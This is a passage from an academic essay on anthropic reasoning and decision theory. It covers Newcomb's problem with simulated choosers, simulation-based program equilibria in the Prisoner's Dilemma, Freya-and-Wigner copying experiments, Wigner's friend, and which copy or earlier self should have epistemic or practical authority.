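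Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues that such an accurate predictor would probably have to measure the woman's brain and simulate her thoughts. If a mind depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious too, and she can't know that she isn't the simulation. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, calls a similar argument the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him. She could base her choice on anything, even the number of letters in an old friend's name, so he thinks a reliable predictor must have a model detailed enough to be another copy of her. The psychologist's formula is a counterexample to that claim, but the argument works for a predictor who simulates people.

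If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Let c be her credence in being the simulation. The expected gain from taking one box is then

c × 1,000,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the gain is $499,500 when c is 1/2. The gain is positive whenever c is above 1/1,001, so even a slight suspicion that she is the simulation is enough.

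On the simulation reading, she affects either the prediction or her actual choice, but not both, and she doesn't know which. Other theories hold that she chooses the output of her reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place, so she affects both. Cooper and colleagues list several such theories, including one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

People who would take both boxes sometimes imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque one. Whatever the friend sees, he should want the chooser to take both. But if she is the simulation, the friend may be simulated too. Neal argues that in that case he may not be there, and that if he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take only the opaque box.

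The calculation also assumes that if she is the simulation, she wants the real woman to be rich, even though the real woman is someone else. In *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), the money goes to the real participant, whichever chooser causes it to be there, and the simulated woman gets none of it. If she wants money only for herself, the million doesn't count when she is the simulation, and she should take both boxes for the $1,000 she gets if she is real. With c at 1/2, she should take one box as long as she values the real woman's money at more than a thousandth of what she would value her own.

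The argument also fails if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. If he read the chooser's genes at her birth, no simulated copy of her ever faced the boxes. Cooper and colleagues point out that a causal reasoner would then favour taking both boxes even when planning years ahead, because no plan she makes after birth can change her genes.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time, whichever choice she makes. Judged in advance, taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues suggest how he could reach this accuracy. He tosses a fair coin, and on heads he decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails he simulates her and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. He is then right half the time on heads and always on tails.

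This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one chooser on heads and two on tails. A halfer gives tails 1/2 and divides that equally between the real woman and the simulation, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three possible choosers 1/3. The table shows how a causal reasoner would choose with each credence. She would take both boxes if the clear box held more than the amount in the last column. The gains and limits follow by arithmetic.

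| | Credence in being the simulation | Gain from taking one box | Limit for the clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | $333,333 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $500,000 |
| Ex ante | | $499,000 | $500,000 |

With $1,000 in the clear box, everyone takes one box. With $400,000 in it, the causal halfer takes both boxes, even though ex ante that policy is worth $650,000 and taking one box is still worth $750,000. The causal thirder takes one box. As with Beauty's tickets, CDT matches the best ex ante policy only when combined with thirding.

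A predictor could reach the same accuracy by simulating her every time and then predicting the opposite of the simulation's choice in a quarter of cases. There would always be two choosers, so halfers and thirders would both assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation, and the limit for the clear box would be $500,000 for both. The causal thirder therefore treats the two predictors alike. With $400,000 in the clear box, the causal halfer takes both boxes when facing the first predictor but only one when facing the second, although the predictors are equally accurate.

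### Dependence without exact copies

Other people's choices may depend on yours even if they are not copies of you. Cooper and colleagues represent this with a dependence function F, where the other person takes an action with probability F(p) if you take it with probability p. The question is whether a causal reasoner can always find beliefs about who she is that support the best ex ante policy.

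In their example, Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora will face this choice on two wakings, with a drug to stop her remembering the first, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. She thinks that Theodora reasons as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora will do so at each waking with probability

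F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority of them did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if the simulations existed. There would be six of them over the two wakings, plus Dorothea herself, so by thirding she gives credence 1/7 to being the real Dorothea.

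If she is herself, silence costs her 2 whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her silence then makes Theodora's silence at that waking more likely by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora is also silent at the other waking. The overall gain from silence is

6/7 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 − 1/7 × 2.

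The gain is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. At either value Dorothea has no reason to change her policy, so both pass the causal test. Always testifying passes too, because if all the simulations testify, no single one can change the majority. The best policy ex ante is 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, while always testifying is worth about 2.08. But 0.36 is the worst possible policy, worth about 1.68. The method guarantees that the best policy passes, but a causal reasoner could still settle on a much worse one.

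Cooper and colleagues prove that a fixed number of simulations can reproduce F exactly if and only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions that can be written without negative coefficients. For example, no fixed number of simulations can reproduce 4p(1 − p). With this function, Theodora would certainly stay silent if Dorothea decided by tossing a fair coin, and certainly testify if Dorothea always testified. But however many simulations of a coin-tossing Dorothea she ran, they might all happen to testify. Theodora would then see the same results as if Dorothea always testified, so she couldn't be certain to act differently in the two cases.

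In a second version of the story, medication confuses Dorothea with probability 0.2 and makes her choose at random. She thinks Theodora will stay silent at both wakings with the same overall probability as she does, which is 0.8p + 0.1. The probability of silence at each waking is therefore √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial. Dorothea can approximate it by imagining that Theodora runs N simulations of her at each waking and applies the formula to the share that stay silent. For any continuous F, a large enough N makes the approximation as close as one likes. But Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/(2N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Each simulation also has less influence on Theodora, so Dorothea still makes the right decision.

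Their most general method, generalised generalised thirding, doesn't need simulations. It gives more weight to people whose behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in your policy. Your credence in being a particular person is proportional to that person's weight times the expected number of times they act. Since these people may not do exactly what you do, the method also specifies how your choice would change theirs.

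In the medication version, Dorothea can use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice. Her credence that she is Dorothea is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. If she is Theodora at one of the wakings, choosing silence raises by 0.2 the probability that Theodora is silent both times. The expected gain from silence is 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she should stay silent, which is also the best policy ex ante. In general, a policy passes this test exactly when no small shift towards any action would increase its ex ante value. The method works whenever F is differentiable, which roughly means it has no jumps or sharp corners.

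However, the weights are not unique. In the same story, Cooper and colleagues also use a model in which Dorothea's credence in being herself is 1/3. She should stay silent whether she uses 1/3, 1/6 or almost zero, so she can't learn from these numbers how likely she is to be anyone. Nothing in the story indicates that anything inside Theodora remembers being Dorothea. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, but that would mean using the choice test to divide credence. The numbers make more sense as decision weights than as beliefs.

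### The poisoned wine

The approach fails if a tiny change in your policy can greatly change the prediction. Cooper and colleagues show this with a bottle of wine. Yesterday a predictor poisoned it if he expected you to drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you expect to follow that policy but consider drinking after all. If you are really sitting in front of the bottle, the wine is good, and drinking it would gain you 1. If you are part of the prediction, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink whether or not there is poison in the bottle. Drinking therefore looks better overall, so the best policy fails the causal test.

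The proof rules out every method of assigning self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions. First, you give some credence to being any exact copy of yourself that exists, and think that your choosing an action makes that copy more likely to take it. Second, you give no credence to situations that can't arise under your policy. Both conditions are hard to reject. The predictor in this case could not rely on simulations, since he would almost certainly miss someone who drank one time in a billion. He would have to inspect the rule by which you choose. If he can do that, you do better to choose a policy directly than to look for beliefs that would lead CDT to it.

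### Players who watch themselves play

Cecile's arrangement for the two donors is an example of what Kovarik and colleagues call recursive joint simulation. They mainly apply it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

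Now suppose the players are computer programs and a device shows them a single simulation of their game, in which the simulated players see no simulation themselves. The real players know they are real and can no longer influence each other, so they defect. The simulated players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either. People who know they will play the game exactly twice face the same problem.

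In the recursive version, the simulated players have a device too. At each level, the device simulates the whole situation with probability p and shows the players everything that happened at the levels below. With probability 1 − p it runs no simulation, and the players must act at once. The deepest players therefore act first, followed by each level above them in turn, up to the real players. Only the real players' actions determine the payoffs.

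This is like a repeated game in which only the last round counts and nobody knows which round is the last. The deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last. The probability that exactly k rounds come before the real one is p^k(1 − p). In an infinitely repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before, the round that follows k others has the same weight. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

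A player who has seen all the levels below her still doesn't know how many are above. Her credence in being n levels below reality is p^n(1 − p), however many levels she has seen. If p is 0.99, she should be only 1% confident that she is real, and the expected number of levels above her is 99.

Thirders and double halfers agree on these figures because a player who has to act knows how many levels are below her, and at most one level of the stack matches that number. A halfer who counts all her moves in her reference class gets a different answer, because she favours worlds in which she moves less often. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an ordinary game that lasts one or two rounds, depending on a fair coin. In the first round, this halfer would think the probability of a second round is only 1/3. They take this as a reason to doubt her rule.

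### When cooperation lasts

Suppose both players follow a strategy called grim trigger. They defect if they have seen any defection at the levels below, and otherwise cooperate.

Consider a player who has seen only cooperation. If she cooperates, so will everyone above her, and the real payoff will be 3. If she defects, the payoff is 5 if she is real. If she is simulated, everyone above her will defect and it will be 1. Cooperating is at least as good if

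3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + 1 × p,

which is true when p is at least 1/2. At that value, the device runs only one simulation on average. With p at 0.99, defecting is worth just 1.04. The threat to punish is credible because, after a defection, everyone above will defect whatever she does, so she gains nothing by cooperating.

The doubt about who is real is essential here. The device also shows both players the same random signals, like a traffic light, but with those signals alone, both would still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

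The same threat can enforce unfair outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues mention an arrangement in which one player must let the other exploit her whenever the number of levels below is divisible by 10. With p at 0.99 and the payoffs above, this happens in reality about 10% of the time. The favoured player expects about 3.21 and the exploited player about 2.69. The exploited player still accepts this, because refusing would lead to defection at every level above and a payoff of 1. If p is close enough to 1, players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the lowest payoff the other can force on her, which is 1 here. They can also sustain defection at every level.

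Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, since people would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain. This is a good reason to think the device would leave nobody worse off, but it doesn't prevent unequal bargains. A player who expects 2.69 with the device would still agree, since she would get only 1 without it.

A fixed limit on the number of simulations causes a different problem, because it leads every player to defect. Suppose the device simulates with probability 0.8 each time but never more than three times. A player who sees three levels below her knows that she is real, so she defects. A player who sees two levels knows that anyone above her will defect anyway, so she defects too, and the same reasoning continues down to the deepest level. To avoid this, the players must be unsure where the simulations stop. They would be unsure if,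 for example, the device needed someone to pull a lever for each simulation and that person might lose patience at any time.

### Programs that simulate each other separately

Both players have to trust whoever runs the joint device. Instead, each player could submit a program that reads the other program's code and acts on the player's behalf. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that this too can sustain cooperation. In his solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a trivial difference in the code would make both defect.

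*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a more robust program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may run a further simulation, until one of them cooperates without simulating. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both real programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

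With the same payoffs, a program that always defects against this one gets 1 + 4ε on average, which is less than 3 if ε is below 1/2. A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If it defects with a small probability d, it gains about 2d by exploiting its opponent. The opponent runs a separate simulation with probability 1 − ε and copies what it sees, so it defects in return with probability (1 − ε)d, and the program loses about 3 each time. Deterrence therefore requires 3(1 − ε) to be at least 2, which means the probability of simulating must be at least 2/3. Grim trigger needed only 1/2 with the joint device, because all the programs above see the same defection and punish it.

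The program also cooperates with some programs that work differently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program forms a cooperative equilibrium with one that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Simulation has the practical advantage of also working on programs too opaque to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

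Separate simulation works less well with three or more players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts almost two more on average when ε is small, and the process may never end. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this, but if that opponent defects, the program can't determine whether it defected first or was punishing another player.

According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), these problems disappear if all the programs can read the same random numbers. Each program uses the numbers to work out how many earlier rounds there are, then simulates all the players in those rounds, giving the simulated players the same sequence with its beginning removed. The simulations must therefore end, and the programs inside them can't tell how many rounds come later. The programs in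 effect build the joint device themselves, and they can sustain the same wide range of outcomes. The paper also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's could.

### If players know their level, or care only about it

Suppose the woman in Newcomb's problem can tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, and she cares about the real woman's money, she takes one box, so the predictor fills that box. The real woman then takes both, and the prediction is wrong. A predictor who is usually right about people who reason like this must be simulating them well enough that they can't tell whether they are the simulation.

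Joint simulation also fails if players know their level. The real players defect because nobody is left to punish them. The players one level below know this and defect too, and so on down the levels. Cooperation may survive less conclusive evidence. With the payoffs above, and if everyone else keeps following grim trigger, a player should cooperate as long as her credence in being real is at most 1/2. When p is 0.99, that credence starts at 1%. To raise it above 1/2, a clue would have to be more than 99 times as likely in reality as in a simulation.

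The players must also care about what happens in reality. If each cares only about payoffs at her own level, she gains by defecting, because the two players there act at the same time and nothing she does can affect her opponent. The same is true of every player at every level. The threat to torture Dr Evil, by contrast, worked only if he cared about what would happen to him even if he was the duplicate. Kovarik and colleagues note that such a threat has no effect on an agent that cares only about the real world. They expect designers to build AI agents that care only about the real world, since the designers want results there.

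A player with mixed concerns is harder to persuade than the woman in Newcomb's problem. The player gains 2 at her own level by defecting, whether or not she is real, but if she is simulated, she also reduces the real payoff by 2. With p at 0.99, she will cooperate only if, when she is simulated, she values the real payoff about 1% more than her own. The woman in Newcomb's problem needed to care only a thousandth as much about the real woman's money as about her own, because she could provide a million dollars by giving up a thousand.

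## Whether any observer's beliefs should override the others'

A technician who carried the two sleeping women to their rooms could tell one of them through the door, "You are in the east room." She should believe him, because he knows which room she is in and she doesn't, and he would have said something else at the other door. If the technicians instead played a recording of the words "you are the original" in both rooms, neither woman would learn anything from it, however much the speaker knew.

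Bayes' rule shows how much a message should move her. The odds that she is the original, after she hears it, are

odds before × P(message | original) / P(message | duplicate).

If the technician confuses the doors one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 9 when he says "east", and her credence in being the original rises from 1/2 to 9/10. For the recording, the ratio is 1, so her credence stays at 1/2. Being outside the experiment, or higher in a stack of simulations, gives an observer authority over her beliefs only if it also gives him information that she lacks.

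### Freya and Wigner

Someone outside the copying may seem a better judge because he knows who he is. In *Thinking twice inside the box*, a talk about joint work with the physicist Caroline Jones, Müller tests this with a thought experiment about two people, Freya and Wigner. Technicians put Freya to sleep, copy her into 1,000 laboratories and toss a fair coin in each. If a coin lands heads, they duplicate the Freya in that laboratory. Wigner stands outside one of the laboratories, and everyone knows the procedure. How confident should Freya and Wigner each be that the coin in their laboratory landed tails?

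Wigner gives tails a probability of 1/2, since the coin is fair. Across 1,000 laboratories, about 1,500 Freyas wake up, two in each of the 500 or so laboratories where the coin lands heads and one in each of the others. If they all pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, about 1,000 of them gain 34 cents and 500 lose 66 cents, so together they make about $10. Müller concludes that each Freya should give tails a probability of 1/3. Wigner should refuse the same ticket, because he would lose 16 cents on average. If heads leaves M Freyas in a laboratory instead of two, Freya's credence in tails is 1/(M + 1). When M is 99, she is 99% confident of heads, while Wigner is still at 50%.

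Wigner's certainty about who he is doesn't explain the difference. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2025) put a copy of Wigner to sleep in every laboratory too, but don't duplicate him again if the coin lands heads. He wakes without knowing which laboratory he is in, and he still says 1/2.

These figures come from counting people in many laboratories. To apply them to a single toss, Jones and Müller assume that telling a copy which one she is shouldn't change what she expects to see, if all the copies will go through the same procedure independently. So if the technicians tell each Freya the number of her laboratory just before the tosses, she should still give tails a credence of 1/3, although she now faces only one toss in one laboratory. Her credence in each result is then proportional to its ordinary probability times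 the number of Freyas it produces, as under SIA.

This rule gives a credence in tails of 1/3 for any number of laboratories. With two laboratories, there are two Freyas if both coins land tails, three if one does and four if neither does. Weighting the ordinary probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 by the number of Freyas changes them to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. All of the Freyas are in a tails laboratory in the first case, a third are in the second and none are in the third, so the credence in tails is 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3. SSA, with all these Freyas as the reference class, gives 1/2 with one laboratory, 5/12 with two and close to 1/3 with a thousand. A halfer therefore agrees with Wigner about a single laboratory, but her credence in tails for her own laboratory's coin depends on how many other laboratories there are.

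Jones and Müller prove that three assumptions cannot all hold here. The first is Elga's indifference principle, and the second is their own assumption about being told which copy you are. The third is that Wigner can be almost sure of something if he is certain that Freya, who has the same knowledge and uses the same theory, is almost sure of it. In the 2026 journal version, they call the result a "classical no-go theorem".

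### Why the same knowledge supports both figures

Freya and Wigner agree that about half the laboratories are tails laboratories and that about a third of the Freyas are in them. They differ only when each asks about "my laboratory". Jones and Müller suggest asking instead, "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?" Freya can be almost sure that she will without giving Wigner a reason to expect the same for himself. This rephrasing helps less when there is only one laboratory, because Freya and Wigner then share one world and one coin.

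Wigner and Freya agree about the price once we specify exactly which bets will take place. Suppose there is one laboratory, with two Freyas on heads and one on tails, and each ticket pays 1 on heads. If Wigner buys a ticket for every Freya who wakes and keeps the winnings, he buys two on heads and one on tails. This is Beauty's Sunday bet with heads and tails swapped, so he should pay up to 2/3 per ticket, the same as Freya. If the bookmaker sells only one ticket, to a Freya he picks at random, the highest fair price is 1/2. A Freya who receives the offer can work this out too. She was certain to receive it on tails but had only a half chance on heads, so her odds for heads fall from two to one to even.

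The same thing happens if they meet. Suppose Wigner visits one Freya at random, and neither of them can tell whether there is another. He was certain to find a Freya, so his credence in tails stays at 1/2. Hers rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and would end at 1/2 for any value of M. They disagreed before the visit because she was considering herself in particular, and Wigner could not distinguish her from any other Freya there might be. Once he can, they agree without either deferring to the other.

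A halfer who uses SSA has the opposite problem. She gave tails a probability of 1/2 before the visit, but she was twice as likely to be visited on tails, so she now gives it 2/3. She and Wigner are in the same room and can tell each other everything they know, yet they disagree about the probability of tails. This seems a good argument for thirding over SSA. A double halfer stays at 1/2 throughout, but only by giving up standard updating.

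So Freya has no reason to adopt Wigner's figure just because he is outside. If he has looked at the coin, she should believe what he tells her about it.

### Wigner's friend

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner introduced a thought experiment in which his friend, in a sealed laboratory, measures a particle in an equal superposition of two states and sees either a flash or no flash. She then describes the particle as being in one state, while Wigner describes her and the particle as a single quantum system in a superposition of both results. His description stays the same even if she sends out a note saying that she has seen a definite result, as long as she doesn't say which result.

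According to *Emergence of Classicality in Wigner's Friend Scenarios* (2025), Wigner and his friend agree on the probabilities of what she will see, but not on the results of a measurement Wigner might make on the whole laboratory. In *Agreement and Compatibility in Wigner's Friend Paradox* (2026), Wigner is certain to get one particular result from such a measurement. If his friend treats the particle and herself as in the one state that matches what she saw, she gives that result a probability of only 1/2.

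Which observer should defer to the other depends on the question. If quantum theory applies to the whole laboratory, Wigner is right about his own measurement, and the friend should use his figure. If Wigner wants to predict what she will say when he opens the door, he can use her description instead. *Copenhagenish interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2025) points out that her description gives the same prediction as his own. When he opens the door, he should believe her about the flash, because she saw it.

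Jones and Müller accept that this original version has an ordinary explanation. They cite work by Lostaglio and Bowles showing that Wigner and the friend may simply know different things about the same physical situation. The problem is harder when someone outside can undo the friend's measurement.

In 2020 Bong and colleagues studied such a case. Charlie, inside a laboratory, measures one of two entangled particles, and Bob measures the other far away. Alice, outside the laboratory, either asks Charlie what he saw or reverses everything that happened inside, including his memory, and measures his particle differently. Bong and colleagues assumed that every observed event is a single fact for everyone, that distant choices don't affect local results, and that the experimenters' choices are independent of earlier events. Together these assumptions limit how strongly Alice's and Bob's results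 can be correlated. Quantum theory predicts correlations beyond that limit. An experiment has found them, but it used a photon's path in place of Charlie.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) contains a related proof that is easier to follow. The friends obtain nine results, each +1 or −1, which we can arrange in a three-by-three grid. For certain settings and outside results, quantum theory and a locality assumption require the product of each row to be +1, the product of two of the columns to be +1 each, and the product of the third column to be −1. Multiplying all nine numbers row by row then gives +1, but multiplying them column by column gives −1. So, under these assumptions, nobody could write down a consistent list of what all the friends saw.

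### Restriction A

Jones and Müller think this problem has a more general form, which they call Restriction A. Restriction A is that, for some experiments, a theory cannot give a joint probabilistic description of what all the agents observe. Such a description would list the possible histories and their probabilities, and each history would fix what every agent sees. When there is only one agent, Restriction A means that the theory gives her no prediction. With several agents, each may have a prediction, but the predictions cannot all come from the same list.

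They argue that copying people produces the restriction without any quantum physics. In one of their experiments, technicians duplicate Freya in a closed laboratory. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room, and each notes the colour. The technicians then put both to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms and merge them into one woman, who wakes in an exit room. Wigner knows only that there is a blue room and a green room, and assumes that Freya was in only one of them. He tries to give a probability to "Freya saw blue", but there is no single observation for that statement to describe.

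Knowing about the copying wouldn't give him a probability either. Jones and Müller point out that outside observers can't repeat the experiment and count how often Freya "actually saw" blue, because each time one copy sees blue and the other sees green. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller says that classical statistical physics does not determine which colour Freya should expect. She can get a probability of 1/2 from the indifference principle, but that principle is an addition to the physics.

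The coin toss is an example with two agents. With one laboratory, Freya sees tails exactly when Wigner does, so a joint description would have to give both events the same probability. It can't match both agents' beliefs if she gives tails a probability of 1/(M + 1) and he gives it 1/2. Jones and Müller add that the restriction can arise only where nobody outside can collect everyone's observations. In the quantum case, nobody can because Alice reverses the laboratory and erases Charlie's result. In the merging experiment, an outsider could record both colours but not which one was Freya's.

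Jones and Müller also use copying to question an assumption in a later quantum theorem. In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2023) make the friend a human-level AI on a quantum computer. One of their assumptions is that "my communicable thoughts are absolutely real". Jones and Müller ask whose thoughts "my" refers to when Freya talks about this afternoon, when there will be two of her. They also expect that people could copy and merge a simulated mind on an ordinary computer long before they could run the quantum experiment, since a single thought on the quantum computer might take centuries.

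### Is the quantum case special?

Most quantum physicists don't believe that a measurement duplicates the person who makes it, so they can deny that the two cases have much in common. Jones and Müller concede that no classical experiment can reproduce the quantum correlations, but they ask critics to say exactly what else is special about the quantum case. They compare the situation to popular accounts of entanglement that present it as remarkable that measuring one particle reveals something about another far away, although finding one shoe of a pair in a box also reveals which shoe is in the other box.

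However, the two cases seem to differ in an important way. Someone who knows everything about the merging experiment can list every observation made in it: one woman saw blue and another saw green. The only reason he can't say which colour "Freya" saw is that the name applied to two women. In the example with nine results, nobody copied the friends, yet there is still no consistent list of what they saw. The quantum proofs therefore cast doubt on whether there are facts about what the friends saw, unless one gives up another of the proofs' assumptions. Quantum theory also gives a friend probabilities for her result before anyone reverses her laboratory, as Jones and Müller acknowledge, whereas classical physics gives Freya no probability for either colour.

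The comparison works better for someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which the friend really becomes two people and the reversal merges them again. But the branches have weights, which copied people don't. *Duplication versus probability*, a forum post arguing that duplication should not count as probability, calls many-worlds physics a great puzzle. Its author can't see why anyone's experience should tend to follow the heavier branches.

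In a copying experiment, a technician may know everything that happened, and the copies should then believe him about all of it. If observed events in the quantum case are facts only relative to particular observers, no one could know everything that happened, so no one could have the same authority.

### The earlier self

Freya might defer to the woman who went to sleep, who knew exactly who she was and gave tails 1/2. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which Elga rejected in Beauty's case, the earlier self should instead defer to the later one. Your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to have each. This makes sense if you expect to learn something and forget nothing. If you knew that reading a reliable weather forecast tomorrow would make you more confident of rain, you should already be more confident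 today.

Copying breaks the principle because one future can contain several later selves. In the single-laboratory case, one Freya wakes if the coin lands tails and two wake if it lands heads. Before the toss, Freya's credence in tails is 1/2, and she knows that every Freya who wakes will have a credence of 1/3. If the technicians then show them the coin, that credence rises to 1 for the only Freya on tails or falls to 0 for both Freyas on heads. The average of these informed credences is 1/2 if they are weighted by the coin's chances, which matches Freya's credence before the toss. It is 1/3 if each possible Freya counts equally, which matches her credence on waking. The principle doesn't determine which average to use, because it assumes that every possible future contains exactly one later self.

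Neither Freya has seen more of the coin than the other, so neither should defer to the other. Their positions differ because the earlier Freya knew that she was the only one in the laboratory, and the later Freya doesn't know that she is.

The woman whom the technicians are about to duplicate faces a similar problem. In the evening she is certain that she isn't a duplicate, because none exists yet. She knows that tomorrow everyone who remembers this evening will assign a probability of only 1/2 to being the original, but it would be absurd for her to start doubting now. A woman who wakes the next morning, like Dr Evil after the message, can't stay certain just because she remembers being certain. She can rely on her memories of the technicians' plan, which are accurate whether she is the original or the duplicate, but she can't assume that she was the one who lived through that evening.

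Merging can make it impossible to defer to all your earlier selves. After ordinary forgetting, you should defer to your earlier self if you can. If you find a note in your own handwriting that says your hotel room was green, you should believe it. Now suppose that each Freya wrote down the colour of her room, and the merged Freya finds both notes, "my room is blue" and "my room is green". Both were true when written, and she has an equally good claim to have written either. She can believe that one Freya was in each room, but she can't defer to both notes about which room was "hers".

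### The original

The original's memories come from her own life, but that doesn't give her beliefs a stronger claim than her duplicate's if she can't tell that she is the original. Her duplicate has the same evidence, including any vivid memory of breakfast or strong feeling of being the real one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1 for all her evidence, and her credence in being the original doesn't change.

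Williamson's view that evidence is what you know doesn't help her. If she knew that she had really eaten the breakfast, she could work out that she was the original, but an original who can't identify herself doesn't know that she really ate it.

A rule that both women should believe the original would also change nothing. They have the same evidence, so if they reason in the same way, they already have the same credences. The duplicate is just as good a witness to the past, since the copying preserved every detail, and a court could ask either of them what happened at dinner. If the copying had blurred some memories, the court should prefer the woman who remembered more clearly. Her clearer memories would be evidence that she was the original, but the court would trust her because of those memories even if she were the duplicate.

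In some cases there is no original. Jones and Müller assume that both Freyas in the coloured rooms are equally legitimate successors of the woman who went to sleep. Both would answer to "Freya", and nothing outside them marks one as the real continuation. A theory in which a hidden fact determines which room she will see would have to go beyond classical physics.

An original and her duplicate stop being equally well informed once one of them finds evidence that the other lacks. Suppose the two women in the white rooms can talk over an intercom, and both know that the technicians left a needle mark on the duplicate's arm. The woman who finds the mark learns that she is the duplicate. If she tells the original, the original should believe her and conclude that she herself is the original.

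## Whether any observer's choices or interests should come first

Once the two women know from the needle mark which of them is the original, they may still disagree about who should have the house. If the original says the house is hers to sell or keep, she is claiming practical authority, and perhaps moral authority too. Others could make similar claims, including the woman who went to sleep the night before, anyone running the world as a simulation, and a majority of the copies.

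### The original

Suppose technicians make nine duplicates of a sleeping woman and put all ten women in identical rooms. A solicitor has received an offer for the woman's house and needs an answer today. All ten accept the rule "the original decides" and try to follow it.

None of them can. All ten remember buying the house, so each should assign a probability of only 1/10 to being the original. If they all claim the role, the solicitor gets ten instructions, nine of them from duplicates. If they all defer, because each is probably a duplicate, he gets none. Each woman could throw a ten-sided die and answer only if she rolled a one. The chance that exactly one woman answers is then 10 × 1/10 × (9/10)⁹, or about 39%, and the chance that only the original answers is about 4%.

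The solicitor can apply the rule if the technicians kept a record. Their log puts the original in room 4, and camera footage confirms it. He asks all ten women to write down an answer and reads only the one from room 4. Each woman can comply without knowing which room she is in. On the first morning they will probably all write the same thing, so he could read any of the ten. The rule starts to matter once different experiences have changed the women, and by then somebody can usually tell them apart.

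The original's best argument is that there is only one house, and other people have long relied on her owning it. If duplicates had an equal claim, anyone could take a share of a woman's property by copying her. The objection is that each duplicate remembers choosing the house, has the same plans for it, and would lose the house through no fault of her own.

Whether the original has a deeper claim depends on what people care about when they hope to survive. *Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider 2018) discusses the standard case, fission. Surgeons divide a woman's brain and transplant each half into a brainless cloned body. Either successor would have been her if the other had never existed, but two different women can't both be identical to her. Derek Parfit concluded that she stops existing but that this isn't bad for her, because identity isn't what matters in survival and each successor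 preserves what does. Lewis wanted to preserve the view that identity is what matters, so he held that there were two women all along, who shared a body until the operation.

Neither view helps the woman in room 4 much. If Parfit is right, and a duplicate made from a scan can also preserve what matters, the woman who went to sleep had as much reason to care about the nine duplicates as about the original. If Lewis's account covers such duplicates, all ten women already existed when "she" bought the house.

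Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view suits the original better. On this view, a later person is you if she continues you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely. The woman in room 4 has the old body as well as the memories, so she qualifies and the duplicates don't. But if the technicians had made only one duplicate and the original had died in the night, the duplicate might have qualified.

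That is a sensible way to decide who inherits a house, since a cousin may inherit only because there is no nearer relative. But it is a poor way to decide how much someone's suffering matters, because a duplicate feels no less pain when another woman wakes up down the corridor. So the original can have a better claim to particular things without her interests counting for more in general.

### The earlier self

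Before she goes to sleep on Sunday, Beauty might claim authority over everyone who wakes up remembering her. Her later selves have good reason to follow the plan she makes then, because it serves them all. Her claim is harder to defend when the person who has to carry out the plan knows that it harms her.

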